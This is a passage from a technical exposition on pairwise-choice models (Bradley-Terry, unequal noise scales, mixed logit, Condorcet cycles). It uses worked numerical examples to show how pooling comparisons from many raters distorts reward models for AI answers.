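| Larger rectangle; smaller one of similar shape; smaller one of different shape | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Lottery slightly better than the safe one; safe lottery; risky lottery | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Three frog calls | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

All three violate strong transitivity and satisfy moderate transitivity. In the rectangle experiment, the log-odds are 1.73 for the similar shapes and 0.71 for the different ones, though the areas differ by the same amount. With a logistic F, the noise is therefore about 2.4 times as large when the shapes differ.

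The model is more flexible than Bradley-Terry, but it still makes predictions. With five options, fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings of pair probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity also satisfy moderate transitivity. Pair choices determine which of two options has the higher utility and, in some cases, which of two pairs is closer together, but not the numerical values of u and d.

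### One option noisier than the other

Even independent Gumbel noise fails to give the logistic formula if its scale differs between the options. A commuter might know exactly how long the train takes but have only a vague idea of the traffic. Let the scales be γ₁ and γ₂. The substitution that proved the logistic formula now gives

P(1 beats 2) = ∫ exp(−t − kt^(γ₁/γ₂)) dt, with k = exp(−(u₁ − u₂)/γ₂)

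where t runs from 0 to ∞. For most pairs of unequal scales, this integral has no closed form and analysts compute it numerically.

A ratio of two is an exception. With equal utilities and scales of 2 and 1, k is one, and completing the square turns the integral into the area under a normal curve:

∫ exp(−t − t²) dt = exp(1/4) ∫ exp(−(t + ½)²) dt = √π exp(1/4) [1 − Φ(1/√2)]

The noisier option wins with probability 1.772 × 1.284 × 0.240, or 0.546. It wins more than half the time, although the utilities are equal, because its long right tail produces very favourable draws more often.

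Because u is the mode of the perceived utility, the noisier option has the higher mean when u₁ and u₂ are equal, but equalizing the means does not make each option win half the time. Lowering u₁ by Euler's constant, 0.577, equalizes the means and makes k equal to exp(0.577), or 1.781. Completing the square again then gives the noisier option a 0.456 chance of winning. With equal medians, its chance is 0.488. The two options are evenly matched when the noisier one's utility is about 0.29 lower, where their modes, means and medians all differ.

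The noise difference has a skewness of about 0.71 in this example, whereas every logistic distribution has a skewness of zero. Normal noise avoids this problem because the difference between two normal variables is symmetric whatever their standard deviations. Thurstone could therefore allow unequal noise and still have equal utilities give a probability of one half.

The better option is also no longer guaranteed to win more often. If the noisier option's utility is 0.2 lower than its rival's, it still wins slightly more than half the time, so an analyst who fits the Bradley-Terry model will wrongly conclude that it is better.

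*Discrete choice models* estimates separate scales for the Toronto–Montreal travellers, using a model that Chandra Bhat published in 1995. Relative to a scale of 1 for the car, the estimates are 1.24 for the train and 0.54 for air travel. A Wald test strongly rejects equal scales, but a likelihood ratio test rejects them only at the 5 per cent level.

### Averaging over people with different utilities

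So far the utilities have been the same in every choice. Now suppose a museum asks its visitors to choose between large-print labels and a new café. For 30 per cent of visitors the labels are better by 5 units of utility, and for the other 70 per cent the café is better by 1. If each visitor has Gumbel noise of scale γ, the labels win a share of

0.3σ(5/γ) + 0.7σ(−1/γ)

Pooling comparisons from people with different tastes gives a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, whose choice probabilities are a weighted sum of the individual models' probabilities. If tastes vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, and economists call the result mixed logit.

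| Scale γ | Visitors who gain from the labels | Visitors who gain from the café | Labels' share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 0.378 | 0.542 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.438 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.475 | 0.519 |

The pooled favourite changes from the café to the labels when γ reaches about 1.12. More noise moves each visitor's choice probabilities closer to 50%, but it affects the two groups unequally. At γ = 1, visitors who gain from the labels almost always choose them. When the noise doubles, the labels lose few of those votes and gain many mistaken votes from the other group.

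The limits are easier to interpret. As γ approaches zero, every visitor reliably picks the preferred option, so the pooled share becomes the proportion of people who prefer the labels, here 30 per cent. For large γ, each curve is nearly straight, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4, and averaging over people gives

P ≈ 1/2 + Δ̄/(4γ)

where Δ̄ is the mean utility difference. In the museum, Δ̄ is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, so the labels win. With little noise, then, the pooled result is a majority vote, and with a lot of noise it follows average utility. This limit assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone has the same γ. If scales differ too, the average of Δ/γ decides, and people with noisier judgment count for less.

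Pooling choices across people distorts the estimated size of preferences even when nobody disagrees about their direction. If half the people have Δ = 0 and half have Δ = 4, with γ = 1, the first option wins 74 per cent of the pooled choices. A single chooser with the average difference of 2 would pick it 88 per cent of the time. An analyst who treats the group as one person will overestimate the noise or underestimate the utility difference.

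The red bus problem can also arise from pooling, even when each individual's noise is uncorrelated. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car to any bus by 5 units, the other half prefer any bus to the car by 5 units, and γ = 1. Each commuter obeys Luce's rule exactly, but adding a second, identical bus reduces the car's overall share only from 50 to 49.5 per cent, because the new bus takes passengers mainly from the old one.

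The effect depends on how much people differ. When *Multiple Choice* lets the importance of travel time vary among the Toronto–Montreal travellers, the estimated standard deviation is about a third of the mean, and the predicted effects of cost and time barely change.

### Pooled judgments of AI answers

Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit one reward to each answer. Pooling can favour the option with the lower average utility, as in the museum example. If each visitor's utility for the less preferred option is zero, the labels have an average utility of 1.5 and the café 0.7, but at γ = 1 the pooled choices favour the café. Picking the café gives up more than half of the achievable utility.

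In social choice theory, a method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), when voters report only which option they prefer, distortion grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of options. This holds even for randomized voting rules and even when voters' utilities are assumed to share a common scale.

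Random Bradley-Terry choices contain more information, because their frequencies show how strong a preference is. With many comparisons of every pair from one set of utilities, an analyst could recover those utilities up to a constant and achieve a distortion of 1. Pooled data do not allow this recovery. *Distortion of AI Alignment* notes that the data may not identify the raters and may contain only one comparison from each, so an analyst cannot sort the raters into groups and fit each group separately.

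Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimizing the standard training loss gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the pooled probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. The method recovers the pooled probabilities if they fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Otherwise, the fitted reward depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

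The fitted order can depend on how often each pair is compared, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. If A is compared with B ten times as often as either is compared with C, the fitted order is A, C, B. If B is compared with C ten times as often as either is compared with A, the order is B, A, C.

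Fitted rewards can also overrule a consistent majority. Take 100 raters with these rankings:

- 51 rank A above B above C.
- 39 rank B above C above A.
- 10 rank C above B above A.

A beats B and C by 51 to 49 each, and B beats C by 90 to 10. If 100 raters each judge every pair, A wins 102 comparisons, B wins 139 and C wins 59. When all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their number of wins, so B gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers A to B.

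*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that prevent this. If each comparison has only one label, as is common in practice, an answer that beats all others in the data gets the highest reward. When there are several labels, the developer can replace them with the majority's choice before fitting. A then has two wins, B one and C none. With single labels, however, the "majority" for each pair is one rater, so the result guarantees agreement with the recorded labels but is little evidence of what the wider population prefers. Following the majority also discards information about how strongly people feel, which is needed to calculate average utility.

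### The cost of fitting one reward to many raters

Dong and colleagues measure the unavoidable error in fitting a single reward to data pooled across raters. In their model, each rater has arbitrary utilities and Gumbel noise of scale one. The reward depends only on an answer's representation, a list of features that a neural network extracts, so answers with the same features must receive the same reward.

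Excess loss is the extra prediction error of the reward model, compared with someone who knows every pooled probability exactly. Dong and colleagues show that it is the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as identical. The agreement cost comes from forcing the remaining pair probabilities into the form σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). The sum has a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)C, with ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ))

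Here e is the mean squared error that merging answers introduces into the pooled probabilities. C is the probability that three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Each cycle's weight is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its three pairs. The bound applies to rewards whose predicted probabilities are no more extreme than the averages left after merging.

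In the cycle with probabilities of two thirds, the best reward's excess loss is about three times the bound if the representation keeps all three answers apart, which makes e zero. With δ = 1/6, ℓ is ln 2. Three independent draws give three different answers two ninths of the time, and the weight is also two ninths, so C is 0.049 and the bound is 0.012. The best reward predicts one half for every pair. Its excess loss is 0.057 when two draws differ and zero when they are the same, for an average of 0.038.

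Richer representations reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because they expose more cycles. Dong and colleagues find this in simulated data and in ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and the total loss is often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

The intermediate optimum in that last finding must come from how the experiment restricts, fits or evaluates the rewards, because disagreement between raters is not enough to produce it. A richer representation that keeps every distinction of a simpler one can still give equal rewards to the answers that the simpler one merged. So with unrestricted rewards and a perfect fit, its total loss on the same data cannot be higher.

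### Cycles

Cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A are the clearest case that the Bradley-Terry model excludes. Its log-odds are differences of utilities, so around any cycle they cancel:

(u_A − u_B)/γ + (u_B − u_C)/γ + (u_C − u_A)/γ = 0

If three options form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time, the three log-odds add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. In the Bradley-Terry model they must add up to zero, because the utility differences around a cycle cancel. Changing γ only multiplies that sum by a constant, so no value of γ can reproduce the cycle. The moderate utility model cannot reproduce it either, because its distances cannot change the sign of a utility difference.

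Under the Bradley-Terry model, cycles can arise by chance, but each is as likely as its reverse. Pooled probabilities of two thirds violate this, because three independent comparisons then produce a cycle in the favoured direction with probability 8/27 and in the reverse direction with probability 1/27.

Some cycles are built into the options, as in Fang and colleagues' example of rock-paper-scissors. Others appear only when raters are pooled, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. For example, a third of the raters might rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but together they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one.

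Adding Gumbel noise to each rater weakens the cycle without removing it. Suppose the utilities of each rater's first, second and third choices are 2, 1 and 0. For A against B, the differences in the three groups are 1, −2 and 1, so the pooled probability is

[2σ(1/γ) + σ(−2/γ)]/3

By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, which is 0.655 at γ = 0.25, 0.593 at γ = 0.5 and 0.527 at γ = 1. The mean utility difference is zero, so the term that normally dominates the expansion at large γ vanishes, and the next term gives an advantage of about 1/(24γ³). At γ = 4 the probability is 0.5006. The cycle remains, but an experimenter would need more than two million comparisons of a single pair for the advantage to equal two standard errors.
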